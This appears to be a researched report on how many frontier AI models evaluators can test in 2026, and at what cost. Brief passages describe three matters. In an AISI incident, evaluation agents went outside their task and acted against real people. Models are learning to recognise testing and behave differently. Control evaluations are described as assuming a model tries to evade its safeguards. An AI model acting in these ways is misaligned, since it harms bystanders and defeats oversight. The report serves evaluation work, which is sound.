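Evaluators can test the strongest models within a few weeks of release, but they can't test every model. Some evaluators now get only days with a model before its release. The large American developers released about nine models in November 2026. METR's time-horizon test takes at least one to two weeks per model, so a single team would need two to four months to test them all.

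### How many models come out

Anthropic released at least 13 models in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with seven in all of 2025. This counts each pair of Claude Fable and Mythos models, such as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as one model. The table gives the dates of some of the main 2026 releases.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview |
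| 30 June | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| 13 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 to 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
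| Mid-November | Meta | Muse Ember |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber, for approved customers |

Developers released or announced about nine models in September, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The count includes Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the developers' own pages, dates Argon's release to 13 October.

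November's total was also nine. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released seven of the models within ten days. The other two, Muse Ember and GPT-6 Cyber, appear in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The count leaves out other developers, such as Alibaba, which released Qwen4-Max, and Baidu, which published a model's weights.

New versions also replace old ones quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.2 Sol eight weeks later, with GPT-6.1 Sol in between.

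Competition gives developers little reason to wait for testers. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war in which Anthropic priced its new models 20% below GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2. Anthropic also began presenting to investors for its stock market listing the day after it released Fable 5.2, according to its *Announcements*. Two more weeks of testing before launch would have delayed Fable 5.2 past both events.

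The pace of releases may not slow soon. After studying AI research at Anthropic, METR reported no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though according to Infobae it had little confidence in that conclusion.

### How many get tested

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, up to late 2025, or a little over one a month. The five developers in this count released nine systems in September 2026 and nine in November.

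METR added seven models to its time-horizon page between January and 8 May 2026. A copy of the page from 2 September, 117 days later, showed no newer additions. It listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR says it has limited capacity, may skip some releases, and gives priority to tests that help assess the risks of autonomous models.

The gap may come more from the limits of the tests than from staff shortages. METR publishes a time horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, and the strongest models had already exceeded 16 hours, the longest horizon its tasks could measure reliably. A second team running the same tasks would not have solved that problem.

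METR's next update came on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The table compares the delay for that model with the delays for three earlier models.

| Model | Release | METR published a time horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 day |
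| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 78 days |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, and METR had to build harder tasks before it could measure the last one. But the delay matters more now that models improve faster. Faisal reports that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, the longest tasks the best models can complete would have become about 1.6 times as long during those 78 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra three days before METR's update.

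UK AISI was quicker with GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December, two weeks after the release, it published results from Zero Energy, a new cyber range with stronger defences than its earlier ones. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. All three models are OpenAI's, so the published results don't cover the other flagships released that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

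### The queue

A simple formula gives the number of teams an evaluator needs to keep up with one test suite:

teams = models per month × weeks per model ÷ 4.3 weeks in a month

The table assumes one to two weeks per model. METR gives that figure as elapsed time, not working time, so a team that sets up one model while another's runs are in progress could test models faster than that.

| What the evaluator tests | Models | Team-weeks | Teams needed |
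|---|---|---|---|
| Every release in September or November | 9 | 9 to 18 | 2.1 to 4.2 |
| November's releases, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one | 8 | 8 to 16 | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| The strongest November model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 3 | 3 to 6 | 0.7 to 1.4 |

Testing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 separately for dangerous capabilities would mostly duplicate work. TecAdmin describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so evaluators can test only the version with fewer safeguards.

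One or two teams could do the work if they tested only the strongest models, but companies tend to release models close together. Suppose one team began with Fable 5.2 on 9 November and tested the three strongest models in order of release. It would finish testing the last of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, between 30 November and 21 December, roughly two to five weeks after its release. If the team tested all six different models that the three companies released between 9 and 18 November, it would finish between 21 December and 1 February.

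Even without bunching, a team that is nearly always busy builds up a long queue. If models arrive at random and each test takes the same time, the average wait before a test starts is

average wait = weeks per model × busy share ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))

If three models arrive each month and each takes one week to test, the team spends 70% of its time testing and a model waits about 1.2 weeks. If each test takes 1.3 weeks, the team spends 91% of its time testing and the wait grows to more than six weeks. If each test takes more than about 1.4 weeks, the backlog never clears. Evaluators therefore need spare capacity, even though it looks wasteful in a quiet month.

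### Which models an evaluator can skip

A developer's own results can show which models need less outside testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) says that the model is much weaker at cybersecurity tasks than Anthropic's Opus models of the time. An outside evaluator could reasonably skip cyber tests for that model, or run a few cheap ones to confirm the claim.

It is harder to justify not testing other cheap models. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark for about a fifth of the cost, and rates both models at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Google says Gemini 4 Hydrogen, its everyday model, scores 57% on a test of command-line work, compared with 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest a smaller model can gain abilities quickly. A cheap model is also more useful to an attacker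 who needs many attempts.

If the strongest model in a family is well below a dangerous threshold, the weaker ones probably are too. But if it is above the threshold, the evaluator still has to find out whether each weaker model crosses it, especially if the developer plans looser safeguards for that model.

Some specialised models also belong on the list. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Adding it to the three strongest November models would bring the work to four to eight team-weeks. Downloadable models need early attention as well.

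### What money can fix

Evaluators can buy more runs of existing tests. UK AISI's 12 attempts at Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, based on the median of $168 per run given in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 of tokens a day at list prices, which is more than all 12 attempts cost.

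Evaluators can also pay for more staff. The earlier estimates for automated tests and elicitation come to 16 person-weeks per model, so nine models a month would need 144 person-weeks, or about 33 people working full time:

144 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 33

At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year each, the staff would cost about $11.7 million a year. Computing for existing tests, at $33,400 per model, would add $3.6 million. The total of about $15 million is less than the $24 million a year METR would receive if donors spread their recent commitments over three years. But the work would take up two-thirds of a staff of 50, and it doesn't include new tasks or expert red-teaming.

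Delay can also make testing more expensive. Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon until 30 November, then doubled both rates. An evaluator who tested Carbon in December would pay twice as much for the same runs.

Evaluators also face deadlines when developers retire old models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. An evaluator that replaces its test suite after that date can't run the new tasks on either model, so it loses two points of comparison for measuring progress. Re-testing both models before the shutdown leaves less time for testing new ones.

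### Is funding growing fast enough?

The table sets METR's donations beside three measures of the work. The periods differ, so the growth figures are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's yearly donations | $13.6 million in 2024 | about $24 million, if donors pay over three years | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's releases | 7 in 2025 | 13 in January to November 2026 | 1.9 times |
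| Maximum tokens per capture-the-flag task at UK AISI | 25 million | 250 million | 10 times |
| Cost of one cyber range run | $85 | $168 to $429 | 2 to 5 times |

The third row comes from the settings UK AISI used in its published tests. On its easier tasks, it gave models up to Claude Opus 4 ten runs per task at 2.5 million tokens each. On the harder tasks, it gave models released since August 2025 five runs per task at 50 million tokens each. The maximum number of tokens per task rose tenfold, even though the number of runs halved.

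The last row compares Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on The Last Ones, the institute's earlier range, with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. Zero Energy is harder and the models tested on it are stronger, so the row shows the cost of testing near the frontier, not how the price of a single test changed.

If an evaluator tested the same share of Anthropic's releases in both years, its staff costs would rise about 1.9-fold and its range-run costs roughly four- to ninefold. METR's donations grew more slowly than either cost, and over two years instead of one. METR can probably cover the difference for existing tests, because their computing is cheap compared with its income. It would have more trouble paying for a set of 30 new 40-hour tasks, estimated earlier at $1.8 million, if it had to replace the set several times a year.

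Total funding is much higher when money from developers is included. Anthropic plans to spend an average of $200 million a year on evaluators inside the company. The field as a whole is therefore not short of money, but most of the new money comes from a company whose models the evaluators will test.

### What money cannot fix

Most of the remaining limits are on access and time, such as the short testing windows and shared usage caps that testers described to Axios in July 2026.

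For example, suppose four testers share a connection that allows one million tokens a minute, and each has the model for five days. Running day and night, each tester could use

250,000 × 7,200 minutes = 1.8 billion tokens

Under the cap, a tester could use 1.8 billion tokens, about a tenth of the maximum for 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five runs each at 50 million tokens per run. At the earlier rate of $0.85 per million tokens, they would cost about $1,500, so the tester would reach the cap long before running out of money. Developers could raise the cap, but testers have little power to insist. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

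Governments can also delay each other's testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their 22 September models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the report when Kelly's article appeared. UK AISI can test the public version of a model once it is on sale, but the safeguards may make the model refuse. UK AISI ran Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched off, so it got special access to that model at some point.

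A larger budget allows more runs at once but can't make a single run finish sooner. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. This limits elicitation because staff need to see how one run went before they adjust the scaffold for the next. A five-day window fits only two consecutive 42.6-hour runs, or seven 15.4-hour runs. Newer models may ease this limit if they keep getting faster, although longer tasks will have the opposite effect.

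UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. If four people had worked on it throughout, their time would have cost about $600,000 at IFP's rate. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This made the range easier than the institute intended. A larger team might have finished sooner, but the parts of a network have to fit together, and someone still has to check the whole thing.

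Better safeguards can make a model take more specialist time to test. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that getting past one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort as getting past the other's. Higher pay may attract more specialists, but training new ones takes years.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks from 23 July 2026. UK AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an August incident in which its agents went outside their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluations that week. AISI had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designed the tests.

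The institute's pause overlapped with September's nine releases. Several of its teams worked on the security changes, which took staff from other work. When a test escapes its environment, the evaluator can therefore fall behind on every model released while it fixes the problem.

Chan also told Axios that models are learning to recognise when they are being tested. Running a test more times doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests.

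### Testing during training

Some evaluators want to start testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argued that harm can now begin before public release, because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal evaluation, supports his argument. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

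Developers also use models internally before releasing them. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Anthropic's researchers were already using unreleased models in their work when METR studied the company. A test just before release would have come too late to inform decisions about that use.

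Testing during training would also shorten the last stage. An evaluator could set up access, choose a scaffold and fix faulty tasks on an early checkpoint, leaving mainly the final runs and the checks on them for after training. This would make better use of a five-day window than starting from nothing.

The extra cost depends on how much the evaluator tests at each checkpoint. Suppose it runs the 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times on each of ten checkpoints, at $3,550 a time, and one person spends two days on each set of results, which costs $2,800 at $7,000 a week.

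| What the evaluator does | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full automated test at the end only | 1 × $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Small cyber test at ten checkpoints, full test at the end | 10 × ($3,550 + $2,800) + $90,000 | about $154,000 |
| Full automated test at all ten checkpoints | 10 × $90,000 | $900,000 |

The small version adds about 70% to the bill. A developer could afford that, and so could an outside evaluator that tested only a few models. The extra work would also fall during training instead of in the crowded weeks around a release. Running the full test at every checkpoint would cost more than the $500,000 assessment with experts and new tasks described earlier, and most of the ten results would be for versions that nobody will use.

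An early test can't replace the final one, because a model may gain an ability late in training and a scaffold that suits a checkpoint may not suit the finished model. Checkpoints may also lack safeguards that the developer adds later, so evaluators would run less restricted models more often. After the incidents of 2026, they would have to pay for containment before the first test.

Repeated testing can also make the tests less reliable. A developer that sees the score at every checkpoint may adjust training in ways that raise or lower the score without changing the underlying ability. The evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping the tasks private and reporting only broad results, but then the developer learns less about what to fix.

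Developers are moving towards internal testing throughout development, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outsiders need continuing access to do the same, and the developer's employees have to spend time supporting them. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that such access is possible, but the five large developers released all of September's models during those weeks. An evaluator with fewer than 50 staff has to choose between studying one developer closely and testing the others' releases.

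## Where can the cost be cut, and what is lost?

Evaluators can cut the computing for agentic tests by roughly a quarter to two-thirds, but computing is the smaller part of the cost of most assessments. Larger savings come from running expensive tests only when the results of a cheap one justify them, or from assuming a model is dangerous and skipping the tests that would prove it. Most of these shortcuts lose information about the hardest tasks and the rarest successes, which matter most in a dangerous capability assessment.

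### Using fewer tasks

Question sets can be made much smaller with little loss. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of testing 30 models on HELM, a large collection of question-based benchmarks from Stanford, at roughly $100,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes Flash-HELM, a version that needs up to 200 times less computing and ranks the models in nearly the same order. With the full 200-fold reduction, the $100,000 would fall to about $500.

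Flash-HELM saves money by ranking weak models only roughly. It sorts models into five bands. The top band holds only the first-place model, and the bottom band holds those in twentieth place and below. Every model takes a cheap test, and only the leading ones go on to more precise testing.

Agentic tests can be shortened much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks and found that evaluators could drop 44 to 70% of the tasks and still rank agents reliably. Its method keeps only the tasks that agents solved in 30 to 70% of earlier attempts. Rankings based on these tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full rankings, where 1 means an identical order.

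Agentic benchmarks are harder to shrink than question sets. A question set may have thousands of overlapping questions, while an agentic benchmark often has only dozens or hundreds of tasks. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a selection of tasks that works with one scaffold may fail with another. And each remaining task needs a long, expensive run. Tests in which the agent trains models barely shrink, because they measure the training itself.

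Cutting the cost of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in the earlier example by 44 to 70% would save $1,600 to $2,500 of the $3,550 bill. That is less than the cost of two days' work by one technical employee at IFP's rate.

### Why a ranking can't rule out a capability

Ndzomga's rule works because it drops the hardest tasks. A task that every agent fails can't show which agent is better. A test of only the hardest tasks ranked agents badly, with a correlation of 0.64. But in a dangerous capability assessment, the first success on a task that every earlier model failed may be the most important result.

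The smaller test also predicts agents' scores less accurately than their rankings. In the most favourable setting, the best selection methods explained 90% of the variation in agents' scores on the full benchmark, but only 65% with an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga says his method is unsuitable for claims about absolute ability and recommends returning to the full benchmark after a major jump in capability.

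Even when testing isn't cut back, an average score can hide a danger. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the average doesn't show how success rates vary across tasks. A model that scores 10% on 70 tasks may solve each one a tenth of the time, or it may solve seven every time and never solve the rest. In the second case, an attacker who needs one of those seven tasks done can rely on the model.

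Ruling out a capability takes many failures. If a model fails a task *n* times and never succeeds, the highest success rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a task in all five runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 45%. Bringing that bound below 1% takes 299 runs, all of them failures. At 50 million tokens per run and $0.85 per million tokens, the 299 runs would cost about $12,700 for a single task.

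Evaluators can reduce this cost by splitting a long task into stages and testing each one from a prepared starting point. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what evaluators can conclude when a model fails every attempt under this method. They reanalysed a 2024 test in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all 40 attempts, ten at each of four stages.

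The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt, where an attempt is one try at one stage. Suppose the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only ten.

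The gap grows with the number of attempts an attacker can make. For a million attempts and a permitted risk of one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failed attempts if the agent always has to start again, or 16 million if it keeps its progress. Even at $1 per attempt, testing would cost $1,200 in the first case and $16 million in the second. Many cyberattacks are probably closer to the second case, because an attacker who has broken into one machine can often stay there while trying the next.

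These calculations also assume that the prepared starting points are at least as easy for the model as the situations it would reach on its own. Højmark and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that testing by stages underestimates the true success rate on many realistic tasks. A related method, in which an expert picks the best of several attempts at each step, underestimated it even more, on every task they tried.

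### Stopping runs early

Another way to save is to stop a run once its result seems clear. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two predictors on more than 21,000 recorded runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After each step, the predictors estimate how likely each outcome is from signs such as repeated actions, error messages and how recently the agent edited a file. If either estimate passes a set threshold, the evaluator stops the run and records the predicted result.

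Shi and colleagues tested the predictors on agents left out of the training data. The benchmarks cover fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), working at the command line (TerminalBench) and using many software tools (Toolathlon).

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's success rate | Runs stopped as failures that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
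| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points | 3.3% |
| Toolathlon | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points | 3.4% |
| TerminalBench, new model | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points | 10.6% |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points | 8.2% |

One pass through SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.5 costs $760, so a 30% saving would be about $230. A lower threshold saves more but leads to more mistakes. On the same benchmark, the loosest setting saved 63% of the steps and raised the average error to 4.1 points.

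An error of one or two points hardly affects a ranking, but it could hide a rare success. On one of Irregular's cyber tasks, the model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs. On TerminalBench with a new model, the failure predictor wrongly stopped about 2% of all runs. The comparison is rough, because the predictor would probably make fewer mistakes on a task that models seldom solve. But an evaluator couldn't tell from the shortened runs how many successes the predictor had cut off.

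Early stopping also tended to lower the strongest agents' scores the most. On Toolathlon, it lowered the average agent's score by 0.9 points and the top three agents' scores by 1.2 to 2.2 points. A predictor trained on older agents may predict failure in a situation that none of them recovered from, even if a newer model can. Success can also take many tokens, as on some of UK AISI's cyber tasks, where the first success came only after 10 million.

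Capture-the-flag tests benefit less from early stopping because a successful run already ends when the model finds the hidden string. Only the failure predictor can save money there, and its mistakes are the dangerous ones because they end runs that would have succeeded. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for comparing versions of an agent during development, and full runs for final scores.

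An evaluator could measure the predictor's mistakes by letting some of the flagged runs continue. If the predictor flagged 71 of 355 runs and none of the 14 allowed to continue succeeded, up to 19% of the flagged runs could still have succeeded, by the formula above. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate but reduce the saving.

Other methods save tokens without predicting success or failure. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts how many tokens a run still needs. In replays of recorded runs, it let as many finish as a fixed budget did, with 21.3% fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to end a run when the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. That rule is less likely to cut off a late success, because an agent still trying new approaches can continue.

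### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

An evaluator could do only short runs, instead of stopping long ones, and estimate what longer runs would show. AISI is developing methods for this. The simplest would extend the line relating success rate to the logarithm of the token budget.

Forecasts from small-budget runs can be wrong because the rate of improvement can change as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* measured improvement in Elo points, the rating units used in chess. Making more independent attempts and keeping the best gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents beat that rate on small budgets, but when results were pooled across benchmarks, every agent had fallen below it by 100 million tokens. A forecast from the small-budget runs would have been too optimistic about the agents. On cyber tasks, a forecast can instead be too low, because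 short runs contain no successes on tasks that need a large budget.

A reliable curve can also be expensive. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied a simple method in which a model answers a question several times and a checker picks the best answer. Measuring accuracy for every number of answers from 1 to 64, to within about three percentage points, took 192,000 answers on a 100-question benchmark. The same number of agentic runs at $10 each would cost $1.92 million. Sarkar and Baichoo show that a better design needs fewer answers, because most of the variation comes from differences between questions, and an evaluator who returns to every question avoids that variation.

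AISI also wants to define a "minimum informative budget". Evaluators would find it by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks. If it doesn't, they have spent enough, and a failure is much better evidence that the model can't do the task. On HealthBench, the set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within the usual published budget, so larger budgets would have been wasted.

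To find the point where more tokens stop helping, the evaluator has to test a budget beyond it. For 71 tasks with five runs each, doubling the budget from 50 million to 100 million tokens per run would raise the maximum cost from about $15,100 to $30,200. Testing the larger budget on only ten tasks would cost at most $4,250, but a sample that small could miss the tasks that need it. The search would also have to be repeated, because newer models make use of larger budgets.

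*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) similarly supports setting a minimum budget. Two scaffolds scored differently on Terminal-Bench under a fixed time limit, and a longer limit closed most of the gap. The paper recommends setting a principled minimum and testing how much results change above it, instead of tuning the limit to the agents currently available.

### Letting cheap tests trigger expensive ones

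Tiered testing saves far more, because it can avoid whole trials. The Frontier Model Forum's three methods already work roughly this way.

The table estimates the cost of testing ten models a year, using the component prices from earlier sections. In the tiered version, all ten take the automated tests, three go on to expert testing and new tasks, and one gets a laboratory trial. The number of models at each tier is an assumption.

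| Cost | Every test for all ten models | Tiered |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Elicitation, red-teaming and computing for new tasks | $1.1 million | $0.3 million |
| Building 30 new tasks | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Laboratory trials | $19 million | $1.9 million |
| **Total** | **$22.8 million** | **$4.9 million** |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the trials. The new tasks cost the same in both columns because the evaluator has to build them even if it tests only three models on them.

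The price in information depends on how well the cheap tests detect a model that has just crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this problem. They treat an evaluation's result as the most severe ability that the tests demonstrate, which is a minimum estimate of the danger. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, their formula becomes

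chance of detection = 1 − e^(−r × d)

where *r* is the sensitivity of the tests and *d* is how far the model has passed the threshold, in whatever unit the evaluator uses to measure danger. With *r* = 1, tests have a 39% chance of detecting a model half a unit past the threshold and a 95% chance at three units. Doubling the sensitivity raises the first figure to 63%. A weak first tier therefore tends to trigger the expensive tests late.

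Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests of abilities close to what models have now and tests of more severe abilities. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how long a sudden jump can go unnoticed. An evaluator who builds only cheap tests near the current level could miss such a jump.

A trigger can also set off trials too often. Models already score above experts on most biology benchmarks, so requiring a trial whenever a model beats the experts would mean running one at almost every major release. Evaluators could instead schedule trials at fixed intervals, as in METR's proposal of about two a year, but then a model released just after one trial would not be included in another for months.

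Some benchmarks have a cheaper version. PaperBench has one that grades an agent's code without running it. This version costs about $4,200 per agent instead of $9,500, but it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

### Assuming the capability

A developer can also add safeguards as if the model had a dangerous ability, without first proving that it does. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as "High", a capability level in its safety framework. This approach mainly avoids the laboratory trial, which costs $1.9 million and adds weeks of delay. The developer also needs less evidence that the model can't do something, and gathering that evidence takes far more runs than showing that it can.

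Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains that once low scores no longer support a claim of safety, developers would have to show that their safeguards work. Lawrence Chan, then at METR, told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready for this, because the tests of safeguards were still rudimentary and had no common standard.

Those tests are a new expense. Some check whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Others, called control evaluations, assume that the model is trying to get around its safeguards. People playing the model's side propose ways for it to cause harm, and the evaluator tests whether the model can carry them out.

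Good safeguards can make this work very expensive. Suppose ten specialists need three days to get past one model's safeguards, which costs $24,000 at $100 an hour. UK AISI found that one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to get past as another's. At that ratio, the same team would cost $960,000 for the second model, about half the price of the trial.

The developer also has to run the safeguards for as long as the model is on sale. If a hypothetical company spends $2 billion a year on computing for its customers, and a filter that reads every conversation adds 1%, the filter costs $20 million a year, about as much as ten trials. Safeguards can also turn away legitimate users, as Kassianik and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that assumes too much danger therefore loses some sales and some useful work. If a trial would have confirmed the danger, the developer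 may need the safeguards anyway.

When a developer adds safeguards as a precaution instead of testing for a dangerous ability, nobody learns whether the model has it. Governments and other developers lose evidence they could have used to judge similar models. The developer still has to test for the next level of ability, where those safeguards may not be enough. Precaution also gives little protection for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

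### Sharing logs

Several organisations often pay for the same runs. A developer tests its model, an academic group repeats part of the work, an auditor repeats it again, and a journalist may pay for a few checks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that sharing complete records would save more money than all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined, even if each record were used only twice. The EvalEval Coalition's project for this, Every Eval Ever, converts logs from common testing tools into one format.

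If three organisations each ran the same automated tests, the computing would cost about $100,000, based on the earlier estimate of $33,400 per organisation. If one ran them all and the other two each repeated a random tenth, it would cost about $40,000. The repeats matter because a mistake in the first organisation's set-up would otherwise affect everyone's results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, had to remove a scaffold in December 2025 after its log analysis showed that test data had leaked into it.

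Shared logs make other savings possible. Ndzomga could choose his tasks only because two leaderboards published results for every agent on every task, and EarlyEval trained its predictors on public records of complete runs.

Logs from dangerous capability tests are harder to share because they could help attackers or leak answers to later models. Government institutes and trusted evaluators could exchange them privately and publish only the number of runs, the token budget and the results. Outsiders would still have to trust the organisations that hold the full logs.

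### Using AI to review runs and build tasks

Reading logs is a good use for AI because there are so many of them. In a test the size of METR's, with 1,000 runs, people spending half an hour on each log would need 500 hours, which would cost $87,500 at IFP's rate. A model that reads each finished log once would cost about $500 at the earlier price. If it flags 5% of the runs and three people each spend half an hour checking every flagged run, their 75 hours would cost about $13,000.

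The saving is safe only if the model misses few of the runs that matter. One check is to have a person read 50 runs that it didn't flag, which takes 25 hours and costs about $4,400. Even if none of the 50 matter, the share that do among all the unflagged runs could still be nearly 6%, by the same formula as before. That may be acceptable for estimating an average score but not for finding a single hidden success.

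There is limited direct evidence on how reliably AI reviews runs. Shi and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether a run would succeed, and it was correct on 91% of the runs it stopped. Their decision-tree predictor was correct on 95%, cost almost nothing to run and stopped nearly twice as many. A stronger language model might do better, but it would cost more at every step.

AI has done less well at building tests, and METR's researchers found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Tasks can be faulty whoever writes them. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Running a do-nothing agent on every new task costs almost nothing and would catch this kind of error before anyone pays for real runs.

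Even an AI that reliably built tasks would remove only part of the cost. At METR's earlier prices, a 40-hour task costs about $12,000 to build and $48,000 for three successful human attempts. Building tasks for free would save at most 20% of that total, unless evaluators also stopped timing people on them.
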